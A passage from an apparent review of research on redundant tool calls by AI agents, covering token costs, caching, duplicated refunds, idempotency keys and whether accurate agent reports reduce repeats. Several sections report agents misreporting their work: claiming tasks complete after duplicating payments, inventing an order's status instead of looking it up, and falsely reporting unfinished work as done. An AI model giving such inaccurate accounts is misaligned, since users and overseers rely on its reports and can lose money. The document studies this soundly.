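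Rana and colleagues found even higher rates in retail conversations, where agents look up orders and arrange returns, than in airline ones. These are the results for their newly written tasks, with the two parts of the redundancy ratio shown separately:

| Model | Retail, redundant calls | Of which exact duplicates | Of which over the limit of two | Airline, redundant calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
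| GPT-4o | 89.14% | 57.77% | 31.37% | 13.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.85% | 44.08% | 31.77% | 24.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.45% | 36.66% | 29.79% | 17.63% |

The middle columns are also shares of all retail calls. The paper's summary table lists 65.38 percent for Claude on the new retail tasks, but in the detailed results that figure is for the older tasks.

The GPT-4o figure is hard to believe as a measure of waste because it leaves only 72 of 663 calls that weren't redundant. The protocol called for three runs of each of about 50 new retail tasks, or about 150 runs. The first call in a run can't repeat anything, so at least about 150 calls shouldn't be redundant if every run used a tool. Either the measure also counts the original of each duplicate or the figures leave out many runs. The contrast between retail and airline tasks is more informative than the exact percentages, though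 all three models are long superseded.

A window of three turns misses agents that fetch something again much later. In *MEMTRACK*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) looked for such repeats in a simulated software company, where agents answer a series of questions using chat messages, work tickets and code. They count a call as redundant if an earlier call was equivalent or already covered it. For example, get_order(4417) would be redundant after a call that returned all of the customer's orders in full. An LLM judge classed 20.6 to 21.4 percent of GPT-5's calls as redundant, and 23.7 to 24.0 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

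Deshpande and colleagues noticed that agents tended to fetch the same item again after a gap of three or more turns. One agent opened a ticket on its 8th call and again on its 25th. Another read the same file on its 9th and 17th calls. A third asked for unread messages on its 11th and 23rd calls, which would be reasonable in a real company where colleagues keep writing. Giving the agents a separate memory tool didn't help, and redundancy rose by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Deshpande and colleagues call this a clear increase, but differences that small could easily be noise.

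In a study of coding agents, He and colleagues report that their detector found a duplicate step in 38 percent of 200 runs. About 86 percent of its flags were right, and it found about 85 percent of the runs people had marked. Two annotators agreed on 89 percent of runs before discussion, with a kappa of 0.77, the highest for any of the 11 defects it covered. People can therefore recognise unjustified repetition fairly consistently when they know the exemptions. The detector's accuracy may be somewhat lower on new runs, because the 200 include those the researchers used to tune it.

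These percentages are not comparable enough to rank agents. The 38 and 82.8 percent are shares of runs, while the 68.0 percent and the figures for customer service and the software company are shares of calls. The share of runs with a redundant call grows as runs get longer. If each call has an independent 10 percent chance of being redundant, a run of 5 calls has a 41 percent chance of containing a redundant one, and a run of 20 calls has an 88 percent chance. The definitions of redundancy differ at least as much as the units. Ye and colleagues count an off-topic search as redundant, but Rana and colleagues do not. A check after a change may be redundant under Rana and colleagues' definition, but He and colleagues don't count it.

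An agent can also make few calls and still do its work poorly. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) had a judge score nine models for economy in conversations with three requests each. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, at 0.696, and made 3.6 calls per conversation, but it resolved only 56.3 percent of requests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.604 for economy and resolved 69.6 percent.

### What a duplicate adds to the input

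The direct cost of a redundant call is usually the text that the model has to read because of it. Since the harness resends the whole context at every turn, a result of k tokens that arrives at turn i of a run with T turns is read T − i times. If the agent makes the duplicate in a turn of its own, that turn also requires the model to read the existing context once more. With Cᵢ as the size of that context, the extra input is

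k(T − i) + Cᵢ.

Take a result of 2,000 tokens and a duplicate at turn 10 of 25. The first part is 2,000 × 15 = 30,000 tokens. If the prompt has 5,000 tokens and each of the nine earlier turns added a result of 2,000, then C₁₀ is 23,000 and the duplicate adds 53,000 tokens in total. Without it, the run would have had 24 turns and 672,000 input tokens, so a single wasted call increases the input by about 8 percent. (This leaves out the text of the calls and the model's reasoning, which are usually short.)

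One might expect an early duplicate to cost more, since the model reads it more often. But an early extra turn also has less context to reread. If the prompt has p tokens and all results are the same size, then Cᵢ = p + k(i − 1), and the total is

k(T − i) + p + k(i − 1) = p + k(T − 1).

The total does not depend on the position i, so a duplicate at turn 3 adds the same 53,000 tokens as one at turn 20. Position matters if the agent makes the duplicate alongside another call in the same turn, because this avoids the extra pass and leaves only k(T − i). It also matters if the harness clears old results, which limits how often the model rereads them.

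Ye and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. The untrained 9-billion model made 8.26 calls per question. The calls returned 13,100 tokens of results, but the model processed 104,400 tokens of context over the whole run. After training to save calls, it made 59 percent fewer calls and processed 67 percent less context.

### Discounts for cached input

Providers often charge less for input that matches the beginning of a recent request, because they can reuse some of the earlier computation. Let r be the price of cached input as a fraction of the normal price. The duplicate's result is new the first time the model reads it and cached after that, and the extra pass over the old context is cached too. Measured in tokens at the normal price, the duplicate then costs

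k + r[k(T − i − 1) + Cᵢ].

In the example this is 2,000 + 51,000r. The fractions below, and the normal price of $3 per million tokens, are only for illustration:

| Price of cached input | Equivalent tokens at the normal price | Cost of the duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as normal input | 53,000 | $0.159 |
| Half | 27,500 | $0.083 |
| A tenth | 7,100 | $0.021 |

When cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, caching cuts the duplicate's cost by about 87 percent. But it also makes the rest of the run cheaper. The 24 turns without the duplicate would cost the equivalent of 113,100 tokens, so the duplicate still adds about 6 percent to the bill, compared with 8 percent without caching.

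The discount applies only while the provider keeps the earlier computation and the beginning of the context stays the same. If an agent polls once an hour, the cache may expire between checks, and the provider then charges full price for the whole context each time. When a harness edits an old result to shorten the context or correct an outdated value, the provider has to process everything from that point on again.

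### Delay, fees and call limits

An extra turn adds the time the tool and the model take to respond. This delay matters most on the telephone, since a customer waiting for an email would not notice an extra 2 seconds. Bogavelli and colleagues give a voice agent full marks for timing if it replies within 3 seconds on a turn with a tool call, and none if it takes 5 seconds or more. A duplicate call that adds 2 seconds could lower the score from full marks to zero.

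Some tools, such as paid search services and credit checks, charge for each call. A duplicate call costs the full fee again, and discounts on model input don't reduce it. Repeated calls also count toward any rate limit, so a later call that the agent needs may fail.

When the number of calls per run is limited, repeating calls can lead to a wrong answer. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model reached its limit of 20 calls in 15.6 percent of runs. Almost all of those runs ended in a wrong answer, and together they contained about 38 percent of the model's calls. A developer looking for savings would do well to start with the few runs that get stuck, since an average of one or two wasted calls per run can hide them.

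### Paying twice

Repeating get_order(4417) costs a little money, but repeating refund_order(4417, 60.00) may send the customer another 60.00. An agent usually repeats an action because the first call timed out and it can't tell whether the action went through.

Li (2026) studied this problem in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* using LIMBO, a set of simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. LIMBO deliberately introduces faults and keeps a ledger of every action that took effect, so it can count duplicates without relying on the agent's report. The main comparison covered nine models instructed to do everything exactly once.

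| What happened to the request | Duplicated by six frontier models |
| --- | --- |
| It took effect, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported a server error | 8% |
| It timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

These rates cover only runs with the fault in question, so they don't estimate how often agents duplicate payments in ordinary work. Runs without a fault had no duplicates.

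When only the confirmation was missing, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 percent of such runs. The check prevents a second refund, though a crude measure of redundancy might penalise the extra call.

Checking for an existing refund first doesn't work if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no refund, sends another, and then the first one arrives. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay, because a lost request and a slow one look the same until the slow one takes effect. To guarantee the refund when a request is lost, an agent must eventually send it again, and it pays twice if the original is still on its way at that point. In LIMBO, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again still duplicated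 the action, mostly because they based the length of their wait on the error message and the service's documented delay in showing new records.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it tries again. The service carries out at most one request per key, so a second refund request with the same key has no effect. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In the tests with slow requests, none of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made up a new key for the second.

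Long waits worked less well than keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule of waiting up to an hour before checking completed 84 percent of runs without a duplicate or an omission, and took 50 simulated minutes on average. Agents with keys did so in 92 percent of runs, in under a minute.

A customer can be paid twice even if the agent makes the call only once. In the last row of the table, the network duplicated a single request and the agent received only an ordinary success message. Software between the agent and the service can also resend requests without notifying the model. Adding automatic retries of this kind lowered the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once, from 72 to 50 percent.

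Agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. Checking such a report against the conversation would often miss the duplicate. If a 60.00 refund went through twice but the tool returned only one success message, "I have refunded 60.00" would match the conversation, even though 120.00 had left the shop's account. Finding the second payment requires the service's own ledger.

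## Whether grounded reports lead to fewer repeated calls

An agent with accurate notes of what its tools returned should have less reason to call them again. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent calls a tool when it takes itself to lack some information.
2. An accurate report that stays in the context supplies that information.
3. The agent then relies on the report instead of calling again.
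4. Wrong or missing reports cause extra calls.

If all four premises are true, grounded reports reduce redundant calls and therefore cost. In the shop, an agent whose notes correctly give the total of order 4417 as 60.00 can issue the refund without looking it up again. Each premise is true of some calls and false of others, so the argument supports the conclusion only for calls where all four are true.

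### Repeated work when the record is missing

The best evidence that a record saves work comes from agents that take over from other agents. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had a second agent finish the job. The second agent always received the same files. It also received either nothing else, the first agent's full log, free-form notes, or notes with fixed fields such as the files changed and the last test run. A model wrote the notes from the first agent's log. The table gives the median number of events the second agent needed, where an event is one action or one tool result:

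| Record received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files only | 99 | 49 | 175 |
| Full log | 41 | 21 | 73 |
| Free-form notes | 53 | 33 | 123 |
| Notes with fixed fields | 55 | 39 | 125 |

Without a record, the second agent inspected the changed files again, reran tests and had to work out what the first agent had tried. The savings held even though the prompt included an instruction to treat the log or notes as historical evidence and verify the files before relying on them. The full log reduced the number of events the most, but Qwen used fewer input tokens with the free-form notes (602,000, compared with 811,000 with the full log) because the log was long.

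KC and Budathoki varied whether a record existed and what form it took, but not whether it was accurate. An agent new to the work also has more to rediscover than one that did the work itself. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) includes a smaller comparison of agents continuing their own work. It tested a coding agent on eight tasks, with its full context and with five methods of limiting it. With the full context, the agent never made exactly the same call twice. With the limits, it averaged between 0.25 and 1.13 repeated calls per task, depending on the method. The agent ran each task only once per setup, and under one method a single task accounted for all seven repeats. Some repeats may also have been useful, since the count includes rerunning a test after an edit.

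Keeping everything used far more tokens, though. The full-context runs used 2.14 million input tokens over the eight tasks. The simplest limit, which removed the oldest material first, led to nine repeated calls but used only 1.15 million. The full-context runs therefore used about 110,000 extra input tokens for each repeat avoided, which shows that an agent can make fewer calls and still use more tokens. Discounts for cached input would narrow the difference in price, and the study has no valid measure of whether the agents solved these tasks. A short, accurate note would avoid the repeats with fewer tokens than the full record, provided it contains what the agent later needs.

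### Repeating a call with the result in view

Agents also repeat calls whose results they can still see. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared two ways of answering questions from knowledge bases and Wikipedia. A step-by-step agent chooses a call, reads the result and then chooses the next one. A plan-first agent writes out all its calls in advance and makes a new plan only if one fails. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent called the same tool with identical arguments more than once:

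| Question set | Gemini-3-Flash, step by step | Gemini-3-Flash, plan first | GPT-5-mini, step by step | GPT-5-mini, plan first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KQA Pro | 10.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| GrailQA | 29.3% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| WebQSP | 5.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GraphQ | 35.8% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| HotpotQA, combined questions | 45.5% | 5.9% | 39.5% | 6.3% |

The step-by-step agent repeated calls even though all its earlier calls and results were in the context, so an accurate record isn't enough to prevent repetition. But how often this happens depends heavily on the model. When working step by step, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B repeated a call in at most 2.2 percent of tasks on any of the five sets.

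Otani and colleagues trace the repeats mainly to calls that failed or returned nothing. When they restricted the HotpotQA search tool to one document, which made empty results more common, Gemini's rate rose from 45.5 to 66.9 percent. The argument says that an agent that calls a tool lacks something it is looking for, and this is still true after the agent accurately reports an empty result. Its mistake is to expect the same call to work the second time. That expectation had some basis on HotpotQA, because the search tool was itself a language-model agent and might have answered differently.

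In one of these runs, Gemini tried three differently worded searches to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer, and all three failed. The model's reasoning then described the initial searches as "underway", and it repeated the third search word for word. The tool had reported the failures accurately, but the agent's account of its progress omitted them. A grounded account might have prevented this repeat, although one run can't show how often that would help.

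The plan-first agent made fewer repeated calls and used less input, but the repeats don't explain most of the difference in input. Working step by step took 3.6 times as much input as planning first both on GrailQA, where Gemini repeated calls in 29.3 percent of tasks, and on WebQSP, where it repeated them in only 5.5 percent. Most of the extra input probably came from sending the tool descriptions and the growing history to the model at every step.

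### Records of failure that encourage repetition

With very small models, an accurate record of a failed call can even make the same call more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this by comparing the probability of a wrong call before and after the context showed it failing. If C is the context, a the wrong call and o its error message, the measure is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)),

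where π is the probability the model assigns and ⊕ means adding the call and its result to the context. A positive G means that the record discourages repetition. G was negative for all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When the comparison covered just four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6 to 54 percent.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the tool had received the call. This still produced 83 percent of the effect, so the models were mostly copying text from the context, regardless of the message that followed it. If each model had always chosen its most likely next token, it would have repeated the failed call in 19 percent of cases on average. Nearly all of these cases came from three SmolLM2 models, which would have repeated the call 27 to 43 percent of the time,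 while two of the other three models would never have repeated it.

Deleting failed calls in full runs multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, even though the probability test showed that seeing a wrong call can make a model more likely to repeat it. The results are compatible because the calls came from different sources. In the probability test, Gumaan supplied wrong calls that the models would rarely have chosen, so showing one gave the model something new to copy. In a full run, the model had chosen the failed call itself, and deleting it restored the context that had led to that choice.

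The models are far smaller than those most agents use, and within each family the larger model showed a weaker effect. The experiment is a reason not to assume that agents use an accurate record sensibly, but it is weak evidence of how a frontier model treats a short, successful result such as the record for order 4417.

### What acting on a false belief costs

A wrong report doesn't necessarily cause an extra call. If the agent's notes give the total of order 4417 as 75.00 instead of the correct 60.00, the agent has no more reason to look it up again than if the notes were right. Extra calls begin when something contradicts the notes, for example when the refund tool rejects 75.00 as more than the customer paid. If the tool accepts the amount, the shop loses money but the agent makes no additional calls.

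Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, measured what happens after such a contradiction in coding. In 4,398 runs, they confirmed 9,595 calls, about 8 percent of the total, that relied on something false about the agent's surroundings, such as a file that didn't exist or a function that a package didn't contain. They then followed 1,606 cases in which they could identify what the agent had been trying to use. In 1,120 of these, the agent eventually made a correct version of the call, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30.3 percent, it never did. Those runs continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed, though the false belief may not have caused all of that.

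StateMirror, the program they built, checks a proposed call against the actual files and packages before it runs. If the call depends on something missing, the program blocks it and tells the agent what is wrong. Shan and colleagues found 79 runs with a call that the program would have blocked, restarted each one from that call, and let the agent continue with blocking switched on:

| | Original run | With blocking |
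| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps per task | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Tokens per task | 805,000 | 709,900 |
| Time per task | 739 seconds | 623 seconds |
| Tasks solved, of 79 | 48 | 48 |

Across 79 of the 475 runs, correcting the belief saved 11.8 percent of the tokens without changing the number of tasks solved. If the other runs were about as long and saved nothing, the overall saving would be about 2 percent. The researchers selected the original runs because a mistake had occurred in them, so a second attempt from the same point might have gone somewhat better even without blocking. Restarting each run both with and without blocking would have separated the two effects.

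Many of these false beliefs were probably guesses about a folder the agent had never opened, and an accurate account of its earlier calls wouldn't have corrected those. The beliefs weren't misreported tool results, so although the study shows the harm a false belief can do once the agent acts on it, it doesn't show how much of that harm better reports would prevent.

An agent can also waste steps without repeating calls. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined what coding agents did after the decisive error in a failed run. In 24 percent of the failed runs, the agent went on repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps, and those runs contained 39 percent of all the wasted steps. An agent working on the wrong problem may never make the same call twice, so a count of duplicate calls could miss even a false belief that wastes many steps.

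### True and false messages about the same action

The closest published experiment to a test of the whole argument changes whether a tool's message is true and counts how often the agent acts again. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used 65 kinds of task in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. They stopped each run just after the agent had successfully changed something in a database, with the task still unfinished. They then set the database to its state before or after the change, and made the message in the agent's history report either success or failure. A model continued from there:

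| Change in the database | Message | Claude Sonnet 5 sent the request again | GPT-5.5 sent the request again | Tasks completed, both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | success (true) | 4.6% | 16.2% | 48.9% |
| Present | failure (false) | 53.1% | 16.2% | 38.5% |
| Absent | failure (true) | 90.8% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| Absent | success (false) | 54.6% | 50.8% | 28.5% |

When the change was already in the database, a false report of failure made Sonnet 5 about eleven times as likely to send the request again. This directly supports the premise that wrong reports cause extra calls. The extra calls also damaged the data. In the 40 kinds of task where the change added a record, Sonnet wrote a second copy in 51 percent of runs after the false message and 4 percent after the true one.

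The false message made no difference to how often GPT-5.5 repeated the request. Its rate depended on whether the change was in the database, so the model had presumably checked it. Grok 4.6, like Sonnet, repeated the request more often after the false message (53.2 percent, up from 6.3 percent), while GPT-5 repeated it slightly less often. Whether a wrong report leads to a repeated call therefore depends on how much the model relies on the report.

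The experiment differs from a test of grounded reports in important ways. Pakhomov and colleagues edited the tool's message, whereas a report is the agent's own restatement. The message was also about an action, while agents often report something they looked up. Some of the difference in behaviour could come from the wording of the messages rather than their truth. The failure message was always the same and stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's own and sometimes included an identifier.

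For lookups, the closest evidence comes from Concord, where agents used fewer tokens when the software corrected their outdated text than when it left the old version in place. That test, too, changed the tool's result in the context, not the agent's account of it.

### What happens when old results disappear

Removing a result from the context can also lead to extra calls, some of them useful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, replaced all but the most recent results with placeholders. The agent's reasoning, its calls and any error messages stayed visible, and the agent could reopen any page it had found. They tested 17 pairings of a model with a search engine on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed collection of documents. Masking added between 20.3 and 91.6 tool calls per question and raised accuracy in 16 of the 17 pairings,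 by as much as 11.7 percentage points.

On questions that an agent answered correctly with its full history but wrongly with masking, it used many more turns and tokens, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to repeated searches and reopened pages. On questions that masking turned from wrong to right, the agent processed fewer input tokens over the whole run.

The main analysis doesn't divide the added calls into repeats and new searches, but the figures for one pairing give a rough idea of which questions the calls came from. With Qwen3.5-35B and the best search engine, masking added 53.5 calls per question and raised accuracy by 11.7 points. It corrected about three answers for each one it spoiled, so if s is the share of questions it spoiled, 3s − s = 11.7 percent and s is about 6 percent. These questions could account for all the added calls only if each had about 900 more, in runs limited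 to 500 turns. That is possible, since an agent can make several calls in one turn, but most of the added calls probably came from questions that masking helped or left unchanged. Those calls could also include repeats, so the estimate doesn't give the number of new searches.

Agents mostly reopened the page they had just found or the first page of the run. They seldom returned to the many results in between, which made up much of what masking removed. Masking strengthened this pattern. Agents that returned to the latest page may simply have been reading the next part of it, since the tool can open a page at a chosen line. Returning to the first page looks more like recovering lost information.

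One reason may be that agents had already put what they needed into their own words. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context when it produces the next token. Tool results made up over 85 percent of the text in the Qwen runs, but received only 25.6 percent of the attention in a sample of three models. The agents' earlier reasoning received 53.7 percent. Attention is an imperfect guide to what influences a model's choices, but the figures support the premise that agents rely on their own reports. An agent that misreads a result in its reasoning could therefore keep acting on the mistake after the correct result is gone from its context.

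The masking results also show that an agent with a short context can make more calls and still process fewer tokens. A developer who judged masking by the number of calls alone would reject it in all 17 pairings, including those where it made the agent much more accurate.

### Fewer calls because the reports are false

A low number of calls can be a sign of false reporting. An agent that invents the status of order 4417 doesn't need to look it up. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in about 95 percent of Gurram's runs, so it would appear extremely efficient if judged by call count alone. Accurate reporting can therefore increase the number of calls, which is a more serious objection than the exceptions above.

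Let n be the number of calls a task requires, m the number of required calls that the agent skips, and r the number of redundant ones. The agent's total is then

calls = n − m + r.

Accurate reports should lower the total by reducing r, but raise it by reducing m. For example, if the refund tool returns an error, an agent that wrongly notes "refunded" makes no further calls. An agent that notes the error may check whether the refund exists and then try again, which is better work but adds two calls.

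In the AppWorld experiment, false reports of success suppressed calls in this way. When the change was missing from the database, Sonnet 5 resent the necessary request in 90.8 percent of runs if the message truthfully reported failure, but in only 54.6 percent if it falsely reported success. Across both models, the share of tasks completed fell from 45.4 to 28.5 percent.

Sonnet's figures can be used to estimate when true messages save calls overall. For every 100 runs in which the change had gone through, replacing a false message with a true one removed 48.5 repeated requests. For every 100 in which it hadn't, the replacement added 36.2. If q is the share of changes that had gone through, and false messages are equally common in both situations, the net effect per 100 runs is

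−48.5q + 36.2(1 − q).

This saves calls only if q is above about 43 percent. Most actions in a working shop go through, so true messages would usually save calls there. But agents' errors may not be spread evenly. The best-documented errors are claims that unfinished work is done, like those Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues counted, and correcting them would tend to add calls.

False reports can also do harm that the count of repeated requests doesn't show. GPT-5.5 sent the missing request again about as often after a false report of success as after a true report of failure (50.8 and 46.2 percent). But its success rate was only 40.8 percent after the false report, compared with 66.9 percent after the true one.

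A false report of success doesn't always shorten the run, either. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills the slots of a plan, such as a weekly meal plan. They stopped 319 runs after the agent entered a wrong value. In one version, they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, while the plan still contained the wrong one. In another, they left the history unchanged and added a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value.

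With the rewritten history, the agent got 43.7 percent of the next slots right, compared with 50.1 percent with the original history and 65.8 percent with the note. It used all 24 steps in 80.1 percent of runs, compared with 60.3 percent with the note. The note had an unfair advantage because it supplied an answer as well as an accurate report. But the rewritten history also contained the correct value, and the agent did worse with it than with the original history. A false record can therefore lead an agent to use more steps and get a worse result.

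### The claim that survives

The evidence better supports a narrower claim that an agent is less likely to repeat a lookup if the original lookup succeeded, the value hasn't changed since, and the agent can still see an accurate report of it. This claim covers only redundant lookups, and the total number of calls may rise as the agent stops skipping necessary ones. It also excludes failed calls, because an accurate report of a failure contains nothing the agent could use instead of calling again.

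The strongest evidence is that agents repeat fewer calls when they have a record than when they have none, as in the handover experiment. The evidence that a true record works better than a false one comes from tool messages about actions, and only some models responded to the difference. Even a complete record doesn't reliably prevent repeats. In MEMTRACK, agents still repeated calls after long gaps.

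Accuracy probably matters most after the harness has summarised the conversation, when the agent must either rely on the summary or call the tool again. Even an accurate summary may not save money if it is long, since the lookup it prevents might have cost very little.

### An experiment that would test it

No published experiment appears to vary only the accuracy of an agent's own report and count the repeated lookups that follow. Pakhomov and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had changed whether a record was true while keeping the state of the world the same. Their own study concerns tool messages, but their method of restarting a run from a saved point could be adapted to agents' reports.

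The experiment could start from support runs in which the harness has just replaced the conversation with a summary. The researchers would save each run at that point, change one line of the summary, and let the agent continue:

| Line in the summary | What the agent has |
| --- | --- |
| "Order 4417: packed, total 60.00" | an accurate report |
| "Order 4417: packed, total 75.00" | a wrong value |
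| "Order 4417: lookup failed" | a false report of failure |
| "Order 4417: looked up earlier" | a true report without the values |
| A neutral sentence of similar length | no report |

The accurate line and the one with the wrong total differ only in one number, so length and wording could not explain a difference in behaviour. The neutral sentence is necessary because adding text can change behaviour whatever the text says. In another test on AppWorld, a note with no useful content raised Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points.

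A plausible wrong total gives the agent no reason to look it up again unless something contradicts it, so the tasks should differ in whether anything does. The refund tool would reject amounts above the order total in half the tasks and accept any amount in the rest. If wrong reports cause extra lookups only by leading to contradictions, wrong summaries should produce more lookups than accurate ones only in the tasks where the tool can reject the amount.

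Further runs could leave the original record visible, to test whether the agent's report affects repeated calls when the agent can also read the source. In other runs, the order's status could change after the report, so that the agent needs to look it up again. These runs would test whether an accurate but outdated report discourages necessary calls.

A program could count the repeated calls, because the researchers would know what each lookup had returned and whether anything had changed since. Counting only repeats would make an agent that guessed look the most efficient, so the researchers should also record necessary calls that the agent skipped, total tokens, and whether the customer received the right answer and refund.

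If accurate summaries led to a repeated lookup in 20 percent of runs and wrong ones in 30 percent, the experiment would need about 290 independent runs per condition to detect the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Several continuations from the same saved point wouldn't count as independent, so the runs would have to come from a fair number of tasks. Testing every summary on the same tasks would reduce the number needed.

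In a second stage, researchers could also test errors that agents made on their own, so that the results don't depend only on planted ones. They could collect summaries containing such errors, correct only the false line in a copy of each, and continue the run from both the original and the corrected copy.

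## Ways to reduce repeated calls without losing accuracy

Developers can reduce repeated calls by changing the software that runs the tools, adding text to the prompt during a run, or training the model to make fewer calls. Published tests often measure calls or accuracy but not both, and they rarely check whether the agent reports its results correctly.

### Storing results

A cache stores the result of a tool call and returns it when the agent makes the same call again. If the support agent calls get_order(4417) twice, the second call never reaches the shop's database. This saves the tool's fee and running time, but the duplicate call and its result still add input tokens.

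In *ToolCaching*, Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that over 40 percent of the calls in a set of film-recommendation tasks repeated an earlier call. Each task compares four films with four others, so many repeats presumably come from different tasks that mention the same film. A cache shared across tasks can prevent those repeats, but better notes within one conversation wouldn't. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that queries that recurred across sessions made up 67.3 percent of 373,678 searches in a day of real traffic from a search agent. A cache that kept results for ten minutes removed 35.2 percent of the redundant searches and 19.3 percent of the total search time.

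ToolCaching identifies a call by its tool name and arguments. When a new call arrives, a language model labels it as a request for information or a command and estimates how long the result will stay valid. The default lifetimes are 0 seconds for commands, 60 for real-time data, 300 for computations and 3,600 for static knowledge. Two fixed rules then exclude from the cache all commands and any result with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less. Among the remaining results, the cache gives priority to those that are slow or expensive to fetch and take up little space.

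The caching rules depend on correct labels. In a test of 50 calls, the model labeled the type correctly for 49 and the lifetime correctly for 46. If it mislabels a command, such as sending an email, as a request for information, the cache could return the first email's success message when the agent means to send a second one. The agent would then accurately report the message it received, although the second email was never sent.

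When the cache was large enough to hold every result, it served 51.4 percent of the calls in the film tasks and cut the time per task from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds. On 113 questions that combined a search with arithmetic, it served 28.7 percent of calls and cut the time from 15.9 to 12.2 seconds. Zhai and colleagues don't report accuracy with the cache on, so these tests don't show whether stored results changed any answers.

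### When a stored result is wrong

Suppose the model gives the result of get_order(4417) a one-hour lifetime. DHL collects the parcel ten minutes later, but the cache keeps returning "packed". ToolCaching removes a result only when its lifetime ends or the cache needs space, so the old record would stay even if the agent itself changed the order.

*TwinHash* (2026) measured such errors. A cache that compared only the calls returned the wrong content in 251 of 10,330 cases (2.4 percent). The rate was much higher when an agent repeated a read after writing something, with 22 of 103 such reads no longer matching the stored result. In tests where data changed without the cache tracking it, up to 66 percent of the stored database results and 93 percent of the stored file results that the cache returned were out of date.

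To avoid out-of-date results, *TwinHash* uses a counter for each resource that goes up whenever the resource changes. When every change reached the cache before the next read, the cache returned nothing out of date and could still answer 7 to 79 percent of reads, depending on the test. Similarly, *TVCACHE* (2026), a cache for training agents, reuses a result only if the agent's test environment is in exactly the same state as before.

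Stored search results can go out of date without notice. In *TwinHash*, 28.6 percent of web queries returned different results over 65 days, but 97 percent of the searches that an agent repeated within one task returned identical results. Reusing search results within a task is therefore fairly safe, and most repeated searches within a task probably provide no new information.

Some caches also reuse a result when a new request resembles an old one. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of two questions about efficiency sensors, one on Chiller 6 and the other on Chiller 9. The wording is almost the same but the answers differ, as they would for orders 4417 and 4471. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, a similarity test would have accepted all 20 misleading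 pairs of this kind, and an added check that both requests named the same things blocked 15 of them.

The cache in that study also estimates the chance that a page has changed. After 24 hours it avoided 97 percent of searches, and only 0.1 percent of the stored results it used came from pages that had since changed. An older design avoided 72 percent of searches with an error rate of 14.9 percent. But about three quarters of the test queries were paraphrases of the others, which makes reuse unusually easy. The error rate counts changed pages, not answers about the wrong chiller.

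### Checking before a retry

A cache shouldn't store refunds, so a refund that times out needs different treatment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts a wrapper around each tool that makes changes. If the refund for order 4417 times out, the wrapper waits briefly and looks for the refund in the shop's records. If the refund is there, the wrapper returns success. If it's missing, the wrapper sends the request again with the same idempotency key. If the records are inconclusive, the wrapper doesn't resend the request.

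They tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator that introduced timeouts, delayed updates and partial failures. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Each row covers 25 runs per method:

| Task and fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
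| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activate customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The plain agent was a weak baseline because its prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li's frontier models usually checked without a wrapper when only the confirmation was missing. The success rate also misses duplicates, since with the wrapper every high-fault activation run succeeded although a fifth contained them. The printed success condition tests the customer's status but not the number of welcome messages.

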